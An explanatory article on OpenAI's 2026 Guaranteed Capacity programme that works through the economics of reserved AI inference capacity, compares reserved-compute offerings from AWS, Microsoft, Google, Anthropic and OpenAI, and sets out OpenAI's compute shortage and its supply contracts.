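# OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity: long-term reserved compute for large customers

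## What it means to reserve AI computing capacity

OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity is a programme that gives large business customers assured, discounted access to OpenAI's computing capacity if they promise to spend a set sum with the company for one to three years. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched it on 19 May 2026 for companies that run products, customer services and agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps) on its models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that customers were asking for certainty and that "the world will be capacity-constrained for some time", as Quartz (2026) reported. He added that the commitments would help OpenAI plan ahead and that it would sell the programme until the current allocation ran out.

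### Tokens, prices and rate limits

Businesses usually reach OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. OpenAI counts the text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and publishes a list price per million tokens. In November 2026, its price list, *Flagship models*, showed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Output probably costs more because a model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token needs a pass through the whole model.

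Suppose a company runs a lunch-ordering assistant for restaurants on GPT-6.2 Sol. The usage figures in this example are assumed, but the token prices are OpenAI's. Each request carries 8,000 input tokens (the menu, the instructions and the customer's past orders) and 400 output tokens. Real requests are not very different in size. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests that one platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026, and its totals work out at roughly 5,800 input and 410 output tokens per request. At list price, each of the company's requests costs two cents.

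The company sends 100 requests a minute from 11:00 to 15:00 and 25 a minute during the other twenty hours. Its midday rate is 840,000 tokens per minute (TPM), which costs $2.00 a minute, and its rate for the rest of the day is 210,000 TPM, which costs $0.50 a minute. A whole day costs $1,080, an average of $0.75 a minute, so the peak is about 2.7 times the average. If the company pays as it goes, its bill depends only on its total usage. It pays about $394,000 a year and nothing for minutes without requests.

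Pay-as-you-go customers face a rate limit, the most usage that a provider accepts from one customer in a given period. At this level of spending, the company belongs in the highest usage tier in OpenAI's *Rate limits*, which allows 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens per minute on Sol. The company uses about 2% of that token allowance at midday. But OpenAI does not promise to have machines free for everyone who stays below the limit. When a model is overloaded, the API can return a "server_is_overloaded" error, and the customer's software has to wait and try again.

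A customer can also get errors by increasing its usage too quickly. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Those who increase faster may receive a "slow_down" error even when they are well within their limits. The lunch company is slightly too small for this to matter, but a competitor ten times its size, going from 2 million to 8 million input tokens per minute as offices break for lunch, would need most of an hour to reach its peak at the recommended rate.

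### Why capacity runs out

The supply of chips is fixed in the short run, because adding more requires data centres and power, which take far longer to arrange than a surge in demand lasts. Switching existing chips to another model also takes time, because the provider must first load the new model's weights, often tens to hundreds of gigabytes. Loading them takes seconds to minutes, according to Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, and interrupts work on those chips. Providers also cannot store unused computing time from quiet hours to sell during busy ones.

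Demand follows the working day. On one public marketplace for inference (running trained models), Zhu reports that the busiest hour of the day carried 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. A provider with enough chips for that peak would use 69% of them on average, or 63% if it kept a 10% safety margin. Nixon and colleagues also found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). *SMetric* (2026) reports peak hours of 10:00 to 12:00 for two large clusters that serve a commercial coding agent.

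This daily pattern does not appear on every platform. *FineServe* (2026), which covers 1.48 billion requests to a global platform, finds no pronounced daily rhythm, presumably because users are spread across time zones. But a provider with customers worldwide can still have busy hours. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treated 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. US Eastern time on weekdays as its busy period. It first doubled usage limits outside those hours, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Later that month, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, it acknowledged that users' session allowances now ran down faster during the busy period, and estimated that this affected about 7% of users. These measures applied to subscriptions to the Claude apps, but they show a provider rationing use by time of day.

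A provider could build for peak demand and accept the idle hours, but idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) models a small data centre in which capital recovery makes up 87% of all costs and electricity under 4%. The exact shares deserve little weight because many of the inputs, including the price of the chips, are assumptions. Even with large errors in those inputs, most of the cost would remain whether or not anyone used the machines.

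Running the machines closer to capacity can also leave more requests unprocessed. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulates a one-megawatt data centre that answers coding and conversation requests. About 3% of requests went unprocessed at 60% average utilisation, compared with 15% at 80%.

Sharing machines among many customers eases this dilemma, because their peaks partly cancel out. Kingsley writes the reserve that a provider must hold for bursts as

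rₙ = r₁ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where r₁ is the reserve that one customer would need alone, as a share of capacity, n is the number of customers, and ρ is the correlation between their demands. With a reserve of 12% for a single customer, eight customers and a correlation of 0.3, the shared reserve comes to about 7.5%. With a correlation of 1 it stays at 12%, however many customers join. Eight lunch-ordering companies in one time zone would be close to that case, and a provider would gain almost nothing by pooling them.

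Sharing machines saves customers money but gives them less control. A chip processes many requests together in a batch, and a larger batch produces more tokens in total but fewer per second for each request. So at busy times service often slows down before it fails. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect as slowdown, which is the time a job takes on shared machines, including queueing, divided by the time it would take alone. An agent that needs 60 seconds by itself but spends 90 seconds running and 30 seconds waiting has a slowdown of 2. Agents are affected most because each step has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up.

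### Three things that "reserved" can mean

A customer who wants reliable access when demand is high can buy dedicated machines, a fixed throughput on shared machines, or priority on shared machines in return for a spending commitment. Sellers describe these three different products in similar terms.

**Dedicated machines** are reserved for one customer, whether or not that customer uses them. Suppose one machine can handle 25 of the lunch company's requests a minute. The company then needs four machines at midday and one for the rest of the day. If it rents four around the clock, it pays for 96 machine-hours a day and uses 36 of them, or 37.5%. Other customers' traffic can't slow it down. But if requests jump to 120 a minute on a rainy Friday, the four machines can't handle the extra 20.

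Waste on this scale is common among small services. *ModelLess* (2026) replays a week of traffic to low-demand services and releases a service's chips whenever it has received no requests for 60 seconds. This would have freed the chips about 48% of the time. Most of that idle time came in stretches of more than an hour, long enough for somebody else to use the chips.

With **fixed throughput**, the provider promises to process a certain amount of work per minute. It can do that work on any machines it chooses, and can use the same chips for other customers when the buyer's usage is low. OpenAI sells fixed throughput as Scale Tier, measured in tokens per minute, for older models and as Reserved Tier, measured in dollars per minute, for GPT-5.6 and later models. Usage above the reserved amount is called overage. In an example from OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, a customer who reserves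 $2 per minute and uses $2.75 pays for the extra $0.75 at the pay-as-you-go rate.

The lunch company has to decide how much of its peak demand to cover with reserved capacity. The figures below are based on the assumptions that it pays list price for the reservation and cannot carry unused minutes forward.

| Reserved per minute | Reservation per day | Pay-as-you-go usage per day | Total per day | Share of midday load covered |
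|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0 | $1,080 | $1,080 | 0% |
| $0.50 | $720 | $360 | $1,080 | 25% |
| $1.00 | $1,440 | $240 | $1,680 | 50% |
| $2.00 | $2,880 | $0 | $2,880 | 100% |

Reserving the first $0.50 per minute adds nothing to the bill, because the company uses at least that much every minute of the day. Reserving enough for the whole peak adds $1,800 a day, nearly all of it for capacity the company doesn't use during the other twenty hours. If it reserves only $0.50 per minute, three quarters of its midday requests compete with other customers' requests when capacity is scarce.

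A reservation can also limit throughput. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares ways of buying capacity for a tutoring system. With 50 simultaneous users, the reserved capacity levelled off near 390 requests a minute, while a pay-as-you-go service with priority reached 748. The reserved block cost 43.75 cents a minute regardless of use, while each standard pay-as-you-go request cost 0.39 cents. At those prices, the block is cheaper than standard pay-as-you-go only if the system averages more than about 112 requests a minute, including overnight. A larger block would have raised the limit, so the result is more about buying the right size than about reservations in general.

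**A spending commitment that carries priority** is the loosest of these arrangements. The customer promises to spend a certain amount, and the provider promises to serve that customer ahead of others on shared machines. If a provider can serve 1,000 requests a minute at noon and receives 1,300, of which 800 come from customers with commitments, it serves those 800 in full and 200 of the remaining 500. But if the committed customers send 1,100 requests, 100 of them have to wait despite the guarantee. To keep its promise, the provider therefore has to limit how many commitments it sells, and it has to sell fewer if its customers all peak at noon than if their peaks are spread through the day.

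OpenAI's own wording mixes these meanings. One copy of the launch page for Guaranteed Capacity offers "dedicated capacity" for production systems, while another, nearly identical copy offers "guaranteed access to shared capacity". In both copies, access is tied to "spend levels" and customers can use the money across OpenAI's products. These features fit priority on shared machines much better than machines set aside for one buyer.

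### A commitment in figures

Suppose the lunch company commits to spend $360,000 in a year, at list price for now. Each request it sends reduces the balance by two cents, which is called drawdown. At $1,080 a day, the company uses up the commitment at the end of November. Its usage for the last month or so of the year, worth $34,200, is overage, and the contract has to specify the price and priority of that usage.

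If the company loses a quarter of its orders, it uses only $295,650 worth of tokens, leaving a shortfall of $64,350. Unless the contract lets it carry the balance into the next year, it pays the $64,350 without getting any tokens for it, and its effective price is about 22% above list.

A buyer who sizes a commitment at list price and then negotiates a discount can end up promising too much. If OpenAI charged the company 10% less than list price (an assumed rate), the original year of usage would cost $354,780, and the company would fall slightly short of its $360,000 commitment instead of exceeding it.

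A commitment that closely matches the company's yearly bill can also leave most of its peak usage uncovered. Spread evenly over the year, $360,000 comes to about $0.68 a minute, but the company needs $2.00 a minute at midday. If a provider converted annual spending into guaranteed access at this even rate, the company would have guaranteed capacity for about a third of its midday traffic and more than it could use at night.

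Capacity is also separate from reliability, which buyers usually secure through a service-level agreement (SLA), a contractual promise about uptime or speed that normally includes a remedy if the provider breaks it. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* includes a promise of 99.9% uptime and, for GPT-5.5, of more than 50 tokens per second 99% of the time. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds. Over a 30-day month, 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime. If all of that downtime fell at midday, the lunch company would lose some 4,300 requests, and the provider would still have met its uptime promise if uptime is measured monthly.

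## Reserved capacity before 2026: from cloud servers to OpenAI's Scale Tier

Cloud companies sold reserved capacity long before language models made computing power scarce. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out virtual servers, called instances, through its EC2 service. Customers originally paid by the hour with no commitment, which suited occasional work but was expensive for servers that ran all year. On 12 March 2009, AWS offered a lower hourly price in return for an upfront fee (*Amazon EC2 Introduces Reserved Instances*, 2009).

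### Amazon's reserved servers

The fee covered a term of one or three years. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Reserved Instances* gives the prices for a small server, which cost 10 cents an hour on pay-as-you-go terms. For a one-year term, the customer paid $325 upfront and then 3 cents per hour of use. At a saving of 7 cents an hour, the fee paid for itself after 4,643 hours, or 53% of the year. A three-year term cost $500 upfront with the same hourly rate, and the fee paid for itself after 7,143 hours, about ten months of continuous use. Including the fee, a server that ran continuously cost 6.7 cents an hour over one year and 4.9 cents over three, 33% and 51% below the pay-as-you-go price.

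Some customers cared more about access than price. They wanted an emergency backup on EC2 and needed to know that AWS would have servers for them if their own systems failed. AWS promised that a reserved server would always start, however busy the service was. Such a customer paid $325 a year for a server it hoped never to run. But the contract weakened that promise by allowing Amazon to end the reserved-pricing programme at any time, as Craig Balding of Cloud Security noticed when he read the agreement (Miller, 2009, *Roundup*).

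Early buyers also took a risk on price. On 20 August 2009, five months after the launch, AWS (2009) cut the upfront fee by 30%. A customer who bought a three-year reservation in March paid $150 more than one who bought after the cut. Discounts kept growing, and when AWS reformed the scheme in December 2014, its *Simplifying the EC2 Reserved Instance Model* put the typical saving on a three-year term at around 63%.

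In September 2012, AWS opened a marketplace where customers could sell the remaining months of reservations they no longer needed (*Announcing Amazon EC2 Reserved Instance Marketplace*, 2012). The buyer received the same capacity reservation as the original owner. AWS charges the seller 12% of the upfront price the buyer pays, and limits each account to lifetime sales of $50,000 or 5,000 reservations. The marketplace can therefore help a customer that has slightly overcommitted, but not one that has overcommitted by millions of dollars.

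AWS customers also have to choose between being able to change a reservation and being able to resell it. They can switch "convertible" reservations to another type of server, but AWS doesn't let them resell these. They can resell "standard" reservations, which carry a larger discount but mostly can't be changed.

AWS's *Introducing Savings Plans* (November 2019) announced discounts for customers who commit to spending a set amount per hour instead of reserving particular servers. The commitment again lasts one or three years. The most flexible plan applies to any server type in any region and saves up to 66% off pay-as-you-go prices, while a plan tied to one family of servers in one region saves up to 72%.

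In its launch post, AWS gives the example of a recommended commitment of $2.40 an hour that saves 40%. That $2.40 covers servers that would cost $4.00 at the pay-as-you-go rate. In an hour when the customer needs $5.00 worth of servers, it pays the $2.40 plus $1.00 at the pay-as-you-go rate. If it needs only $2.00 worth, it still pays $2.40, which is $0.40 more than it would have paid without the plan. The customer breaks even when it uses 60% of what the commitment covers. This applies to each hour separately, so heavier use in one hour can't offset unused commitment in another.

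The post promises lower prices but not guaranteed capacity. In 2009, a customer could get the discount and a guaranteed server in one purchase. A savings plan provided only the discount, though it was much better suited to changing needs.

### From servers to models

A company that buys tokens cannot reserve a server, because the provider decides which machines run the model. To sell reserved capacity, providers therefore had to invent units to measure the work a model does, and each chose a different one.

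Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, was early to offer reserved capacity. According to Mullier (2024), in *Unveiling Azure OpenAI Service Provisioned Reservations and hourly pricing*, it launched provisioned throughput units (PTUs) in late summer 2023 to deal with "noisy neighbours", customers whose traffic slows everyone else down. A PTU is a fixed amount of processing capacity that handles a different number of tokens depending on the model. Buyers at first had to commit for at least 30 days. In August 2024 Microsoft dropped that minimum, began selling PTUs by the hour and introduced discounted one-month and one-year reservations.

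For GPT-4o, the hourly price in January 2025 was about $1 per unit. A one-month reservation cut it by 64%, to $0.3562, and a one-year reservation by 70%, to $0.3028. Few customers would run a permanent service at the hourly price, so these discounts overstate the practical saving. A month's reservation costs as much as 260 hours at the hourly price, so it is cheaper for anything that runs longer than eleven days. Extending the commitment from a month to a year saves only another 15%.

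The effective price of reserved capacity depends heavily on how much of it is used. In a worked example from Microsoft, 25 units could handle 62,500 input and 50,000 output tokens per minute in a test. They cost $6,500 a month with a reservation, or $1.34 per million tokens at full load around the clock. If the units were busy only 37.5% of the time, like the lunch-ordering company's dedicated machines in the previous section, each million tokens would cost $3.57.

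The word "reservation" is misleading here, because a reservation only lowers the customer's bill. Microsoft holds capacity once the customer creates a deployment, a running copy of a model with a set number of PTUs. It advises customers to create the deployment before buying a reservation, since they could otherwise commit to a year of PTUs and find that the region has none free. It also warns against shrinking a deployment at night and enlarging it in the morning, because another customer may have taken the capacity.

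**Google** measures its Provisioned Throughput in generative AI scale units (GSUs). Each GSU processes a certain number of tokens per second, and expensive kinds of token use it up faster. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, in a copy from May 2025, gives an example with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model. A customer sends ten requests a second, each with 1,000 text tokens and 500 audio tokens, and receives 300 tokens back. An audio token counts as 7 text tokens and an output token as 4, so a request amounts to

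1,000 + (500 × 7) + (300 × 4) = 5,700 tokens.

Ten requests a second come to 57,000 tokens per second. One GSU handles 3,360 tokens per second, so the customer needs 17. Google charged $2,700 a month per GSU with a one-month commitment, $2,400 a month with a three-month commitment and $2,000 a month with a one-year commitment. The 17 GSUs therefore cost between $34,000 a month with the one-year commitment and $45,900 with the one-month commitment.

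At the pay-as-you-go prices on the same page, the same traffic would cost about $21,500 over 30 days. At least for this model, the customer pays roughly 55% more for the assurance, even with the discount for a one-year commitment and no idle time.

Under Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput*, as of December 2026, a customer can't cancel during the term and must keep paying even if Google retires the model. The customer can move its GSUs to another model from the same developer, usually within ten business days. Processing an order takes from a few minutes to a few weeks, and Google may decline it if it lacks capacity.

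**Amazon** has sold two such products on Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. The older one, Provisioned Throughput, is sold in model units, each with a maximum number of input and output tokens per minute. In May 2024, AWS offered them by the hour with no commitment, or for one or six months, according to its *Agents for Amazon Bedrock now supports Provisioned Throughput pricing model*. Customers who adapt a model with their own data must buy model units to run it, according to AWS's *Increase model invocation capacity with Provisioned Throughput in Amazon Bedrock*.

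AWS announced the newer product in November 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). Customers reserve input and output tokens per minute separately, for one or three months, and any usage above the reservation moves to pay-as-you-go service. Separate reservations suit workloads that use unequal amounts of input and output. The lunch company sends twenty input tokens for every output token it receives, so it would waste much of a bundle with equal amounts of each. At launch, the tier supported only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a target of 99.5% uptime.

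Anthropic's Priority Tier worked in nearly the same way. In Anthropic's *Service tiers*, a customer commits to a number of input and output tokens per minute for one model version, over 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. Anthropic serves these requests before all others and sends any beyond the commitment to its standard service. Text that the model has recently processed and stored in a cache counts for a tenth as much, so a customer that reuses text can reserve much less capacity. If 7,000 of the lunch company's 8,000 input tokens per request were the same menu and instructions each time (an assumed split), each request would count as 1,700 input tokens, and the company could cover its midday peak with 170,000 input TPM instead of 800,000.

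Anthropic was still advertising Priority Tier in August 2025. By November 2026 it had stopped selling new commitments, and its latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, didn't support existing ones.

| Product | Unit | Terms | Published reward for commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft PTU (GPT-4o, January 2025) | Processing capacity for any supported model | Hourly, 1 month, 1 year | 64% or 70% below the hourly price |
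| Google GSU (May 2025) | Weighted tokens per second | 1 week, 1 month, 3 months, 1 year | 3 months 11%, 1 year 26% below the one-month price |
| Bedrock model unit (May 2024) | TPM for one model | No commitment, 1 month, 6 months | Lower hourly price, no percentage stated |
| Bedrock Reserved tier (November 2025) | Input and output TPM | 1 or 3 months | None stated |
| Anthropic Priority Tier (closed to new buyers by November 2026) | Input and output TPM for one model version | 1, 3, 6 or 12 months | None stated |

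None of these terms exceeds a year, while AWS has offered three-year terms for servers since 2009. A long commitment makes more sense for a server, which will still run the customer's software in three years, than for a model, which can fall behind its successors within months. Microsoft's PTUs handle this risk best because the customer can move them to any supported model without Microsoft's approval.

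### OpenAI's dedicated instances

OpenAI's first known offer of reserved capacity was a service called Foundry. Screenshots of a product brief for it leaked on social media in February 2023, before OpenAI had announced anything (Torres, 2023, *OpenAI Launches New Developer Program Foundry*). The brief described a "static allocation" of computing capacity for one customer, with 99.5% uptime. According to DCD's *OpenAI Foundry to offer dedicated compute for customers to run AI workloads*, a lightweight version of GPT-3.5 cost $26,000 a month on a three-month commitment, or $264,000 for a year. A larger model, identified only as "DV", cost $78,000 a month or $792,000 for a year.

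The leak was very probably genuine. In March 2023 OpenAI announced dedicated instances in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* and said they could make economic sense above roughly 450 million tokens a day. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's price at the time, $2 per million tokens, that volume would have cost $900 a day, or $27,000 over 30 days, which is almost exactly the leaked monthly price.

The Foundry prices also match those in OpenAI's *Reserved Capacity*, which appeared on a preview copy of the company's website in February 2026. OpenAI prices everything there in units that cost $260 a month on a three-month commitment or $220 a month on a one-year commitment. At the three-month rate, the 100 units for GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $26,000 a month and the 300 for the original GPT-4 cost $78,000, the same figures as in the Foundry brief. Microsoft's monthly reservation for a GPT-4o PTU also costs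 $260. OpenAI ran its API on Azure in 2023, so the two companies may have been pricing the same underlying unit, though the matching prices don't prove it.

A GPT-5 instance takes 270 units:

270 × $260 = $70,200 a month.

OpenAI requires at least three instances, so the minimum price is $210,600 a month, or $631,800 for the shortest term of three months. With a one-year commitment, three instances cost $178,200 a month, about 15% less, or $2,138,400 in total. A customer who instead renewed the three-month term three times would pay $2,527,200 over the year. Stopping after nine months would bring the total to $1,895,400, less than the annual price. The longer commitment therefore makes financial sense only for a customer who is fairly sure it will still want GPT-5 in the last quarter.

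Three instances cost $7,020 a day, six and a half times what the lunch company spends on tokens. For that money, the customer decides how heavily to load the machines, trading speed for volume, and when to move to a newer version of the model. It also has engineers on call. But OpenAI bases the rent on the cost of running the machines, so the customer has to work out for itself how many tokens they can process. A cut in token prices does not change the rent. The customer benefits only if the cut comes from a more efficient model and it switches to that model.

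Few companies need machines on this scale. OpenAI's minimum for GPT-4o was three instances of 500 units each, or $390,000 a month. Azure customers could start with 50 PTUs, which at $260 each would cost $13,000 a month. OpenAI had no comparably small product until it began selling throughput instead of machines.

### Batch, Flex and Priority

On 23 April 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), OpenAI introduced two ways to pay less than list price. Customers who steadily used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo could commit to a set number of tokens per minute and get a discount of 10% to 50%, depending on the size of the commitment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing more enterprise-grade features for API customers* (2024). For less urgent work, customers could use the Batch API, which returns results within 24 hours at half price.

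Batch moves such work out of the busy hours. If the lunch company wants to sort the day's customer complaints by topic, it doesn't matter whether this happens at noon or at three in the morning, so OpenAI can run the job on chips that would otherwise be idle.

OpenAI later added Flex, first for its o3 and o4-mini models (McKay, *OpenAI Introduces 'Flex Processing'*). Flex charges the same rates as Batch, but customers send ordinary requests and wait for the answer. Answers can be slow, and sometimes none arrives. OpenAI's *Flex processing* warns of "occasional resource unavailability" and suggests a 15-minute timeout.

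With Priority processing, the customer pays more per token, without a commitment, for faster and steadier responses at busy times. Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026), a notice from a maker of forum software, lists the input prices for GPT-5.4 on 9 March 2026 as $1.25 per million tokens on Flex, $2.50 on the standard service and $5.00 on Priority, which was about 1.5 times as fast as standard. Amazon introduced its own Priority and Flex tiers on Bedrock in November 2025, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025) puts Priority's gain in output speed at up to 25% for most models.

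A customer can choose the tier separately for each request. The lunch company could pay for Priority from 11:00 to 15:00 and use the standard service for the rest of the day, which no reservation in this section allows. However, OpenAI's *Priority Processing for API Customers* says that the company may move part of a customer's traffic to the standard service if that traffic grows too fast. A large business whose orders all arrive at noon could therefore lose priority for some of its requests when demand peaks. OpenAI advises customers who regularly reach this limit to buy Scale Tier.

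On 30 July 2026 OpenAI renamed the service Fast mode. OpenAI's *Changelog* promised speeds of up to 2.5 times standard for GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a minimum speed for models up to GPT-5.6 but not for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, for which it still lists 99.9% uptime.

### What Scale Tier cost

Through Scale Tier, OpenAI sells throughput in blocks called token units. Each unit covers one version of one model for at least 30 days. According to OpenAI's *API Platform*, customers who have signed an order form can add and remove units through their online accounts. For older models, customers bought input and output units separately and had to predict the ratio between them. From GPT-5.4 onwards, one unit covers both, and output tokens are weighted by their price relative to input tokens, so one GPT-5.4 output token counts as six input tokens.

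In a copy of the price sheet from July 2026, OpenAI charged $750 a day for a GPT-5.5 unit of 50,000 TPM. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the unit could process at most

50,000 × 1,440 = 72 million input-equivalent tokens a day.

At GPT-5.5's standard pay-as-you-go price of $5 per million, those tokens would have cost $360, so even a fully used unit cost more than twice as much. At the Priority price of $12.50 per million, they would have cost $900, so the unit saved money only if the customer used more than about 83% of it ($750 ÷ $900). That meant averaging more than 41,667 TPM, day and night, for at least 30 days.

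This held for any mix of input and output tokens, because the unit weights them by price. Caching complicates the comparison a little, since each model has its own weight for cached tokens.

The break-even point was similar for other models. The following figures compare the July 2026 Scale Tier prices with OpenAI's Priority prices (for models with separate units, they refer to input tokens).

| Model | Scale Tier unit per day | Same tokens at Priority price | Break-even use |
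|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $75 | $126 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | $110 | $151 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | $75 | $90 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | $300 | $360 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $100 | $108 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | $750 | $900 | 83% |

From GPT-5 on, OpenAI seems to have priced most units at five sixths of the Priority rate. A customer could leave up to a sixth of a GPT-5.5 unit unused without paying more than it would with Priority, compared with two fifths of an o3 unit.

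Suppose the lunch company moves to GPT-5.5 with the same traffic and no caching. Each request then counts as 8,000 + (400 × 6) = 10,400 tokens, so the company needs 1.04 million TPM at midday and 260,000 TPM for the rest of the day. Covering the peak takes 21 units and costs $15,750 a day, with 63% of the capacity idle. Sending everything through Priority costs $7,020. The cheapest way to get a speed promise on all requests is to buy five units for the round-the-clock traffic and send the rest through Priority, which costs $6,270. The standard service would handle the same requests for $2,808, but without a speed promise.

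Customers paid the premium over the standard service for the 99.9% uptime described in the previous section and for the speed promise, which OpenAI has to keep 99% of the time. OpenAI's dedicated instances had 99.5% uptime. OpenAI calculates the speed from the median request in each five-minute period, so half of the requests in a period can be slower without breaking the promise. If the 99% refers to five-minute periods over a 30-day month, OpenAI could also miss the target for a little over seven hours a month, including at midday. Customers with enterprise agreements could receive service credits when OpenAI missed its targets.

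But Priority gave enterprise customers the same uptime and speed promises for GPT-5.5 without any commitment. The difference was that each Scale Tier unit added its 50,000 TPM to the customer's rate limits, while Priority traffic counted towards the limits the customer already had. To raise its limit by a million TPM in this way, a customer had to buy 20 units, for $15,000 a day.

In April 2024, a customer who committed to a level of throughput paid up to 50% less than list price. By July 2026, a customer who reserved GPT-5.5 through Scale Tier paid at least 108% more than list price. The later customer got firmer promises and took a smaller risk, since it could give up a unit after 30 days and lose no more than $22,500. The longest commitment on the OpenAI price lists described here was the one-year term for dedicated instances.

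## January to May 2026: the shortage of computing capacity and OpenAI's spending commitments

In early 2026, use of AI models grew much faster than their developers could add computing capacity, largely because programmers had begun to hand whole coding tasks to agents. Anthropic had particular trouble keeping up. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. Companies use gigawatts, a measure of electrical power, to compare data centres that contain different chips. If OpenAI was right, Anthropic's capacity would take a year to double or triple, while its sales had more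 than tripled in about three months.

The shortage affected Anthropic's customers. Anthropic tightened its busy-hour limits in March, and Kim reported in April that Claude often went down because of heavy demand, in an article arguing that the company had bought too little capacity. This is one user's experience, and the price Anthropic paid for more machines is stronger evidence of the shortage. On 20 May, the day after OpenAI launched Guaranteed Capacity, The Information reported that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for compute from SpaceX, which had absorbed the rival developer xAI, though either company could end the deal early. That comes to $15 billion a year, half of the run-rate revenue Anthropic had announced in April.

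OpenAI's usage was also growing. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported API traffic of more than 15 billion tokens per minute and growth of more than 70% a month in usage of Codex, its coding agent. At that rate, Codex usage would triple in just over two months, while OpenAI's total capacity had taken a year to triple.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued that the company was losing sales because of the shortage. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and gave the figures in the first two columns below. The last column is the ratio of the two.

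| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | more than $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar took the steady ratio as a sign that capacity limited revenue. But the ratio would also have stayed steady if OpenAI had bought more capacity whenever sales rose. The growth of Codex is better evidence of a shortage, because no provider can expand its capacity by 70% a month.

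### What OpenAI had running and what it had ordered

In an early April memo to investors, OpenAI compared its 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025 with Anthropic's 1.4 GW and said that its lead was widening. It had identified more than 8 GW and planned to have 30 GW by 2030. The figure for Anthropic deserves some caution because it was OpenAI's estimate of a competitor's capacity, made when, as Quartz (2026) noted, both companies were moving towards going public. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

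Most of OpenAI's planned American capacity belonged to Stargate, a $500 billion project it had announced in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven sites as of mid-April 2026, with more than 9 GW planned in total. Only the Abilene, Texas, site was running, at about 0.6 GW. Builders had started there in the second quarter of 2024 and expected to reach the full 1.2 GW in the third quarter of 2026. Five other sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, were to provide between 1.2 and 2.2 GW each, and Epoch AI did not expect all five to be complete until late 2028. The seventh, in Ohio, was small and had no completion date.

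Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 GW in 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that "securing" means signing contracts. Capacity contracted from a data centre due in 2028 couldn't serve a business that needed more tokens in May 2026.

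Some of the planned capacity was also likely to arrive late. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that developers were delaying or cancelling roughly half of the American data centres due to open, partly because electrical components were scarce. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and chose to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 0.9 GW site, so at least one large buyer still wanted more capacity.

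### The supply contracts

OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, according to Epoch AI's data on chip users, so it depends on long contracts with companies that own the chips. The largest contract, with Oracle, is reportedly worth $300 billion over roughly five years (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI*, 2025) and starts in 2027 (Bowden, *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers*, 2025). In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. In February 2026, Amazon announced that the two companies had expanded this agreement by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 GW of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, listed OpenAI's other large agreements in late 2025.

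| Supplier | Value | Length | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About 5 years from 2027 | 4.5 GW |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| Amazon, first agreement | $38 billion | 7 years | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips |
| Amazon, expansion | $100 billion | 8 years | About 2 GW |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | To 2029 | Not stated |
| AMD (chips) | About $90 billion (estimate) | Not disclosed | 6 GW |
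| Nvidia (chips) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | At least 10 GW |
| Broadcom (chips) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 GW |

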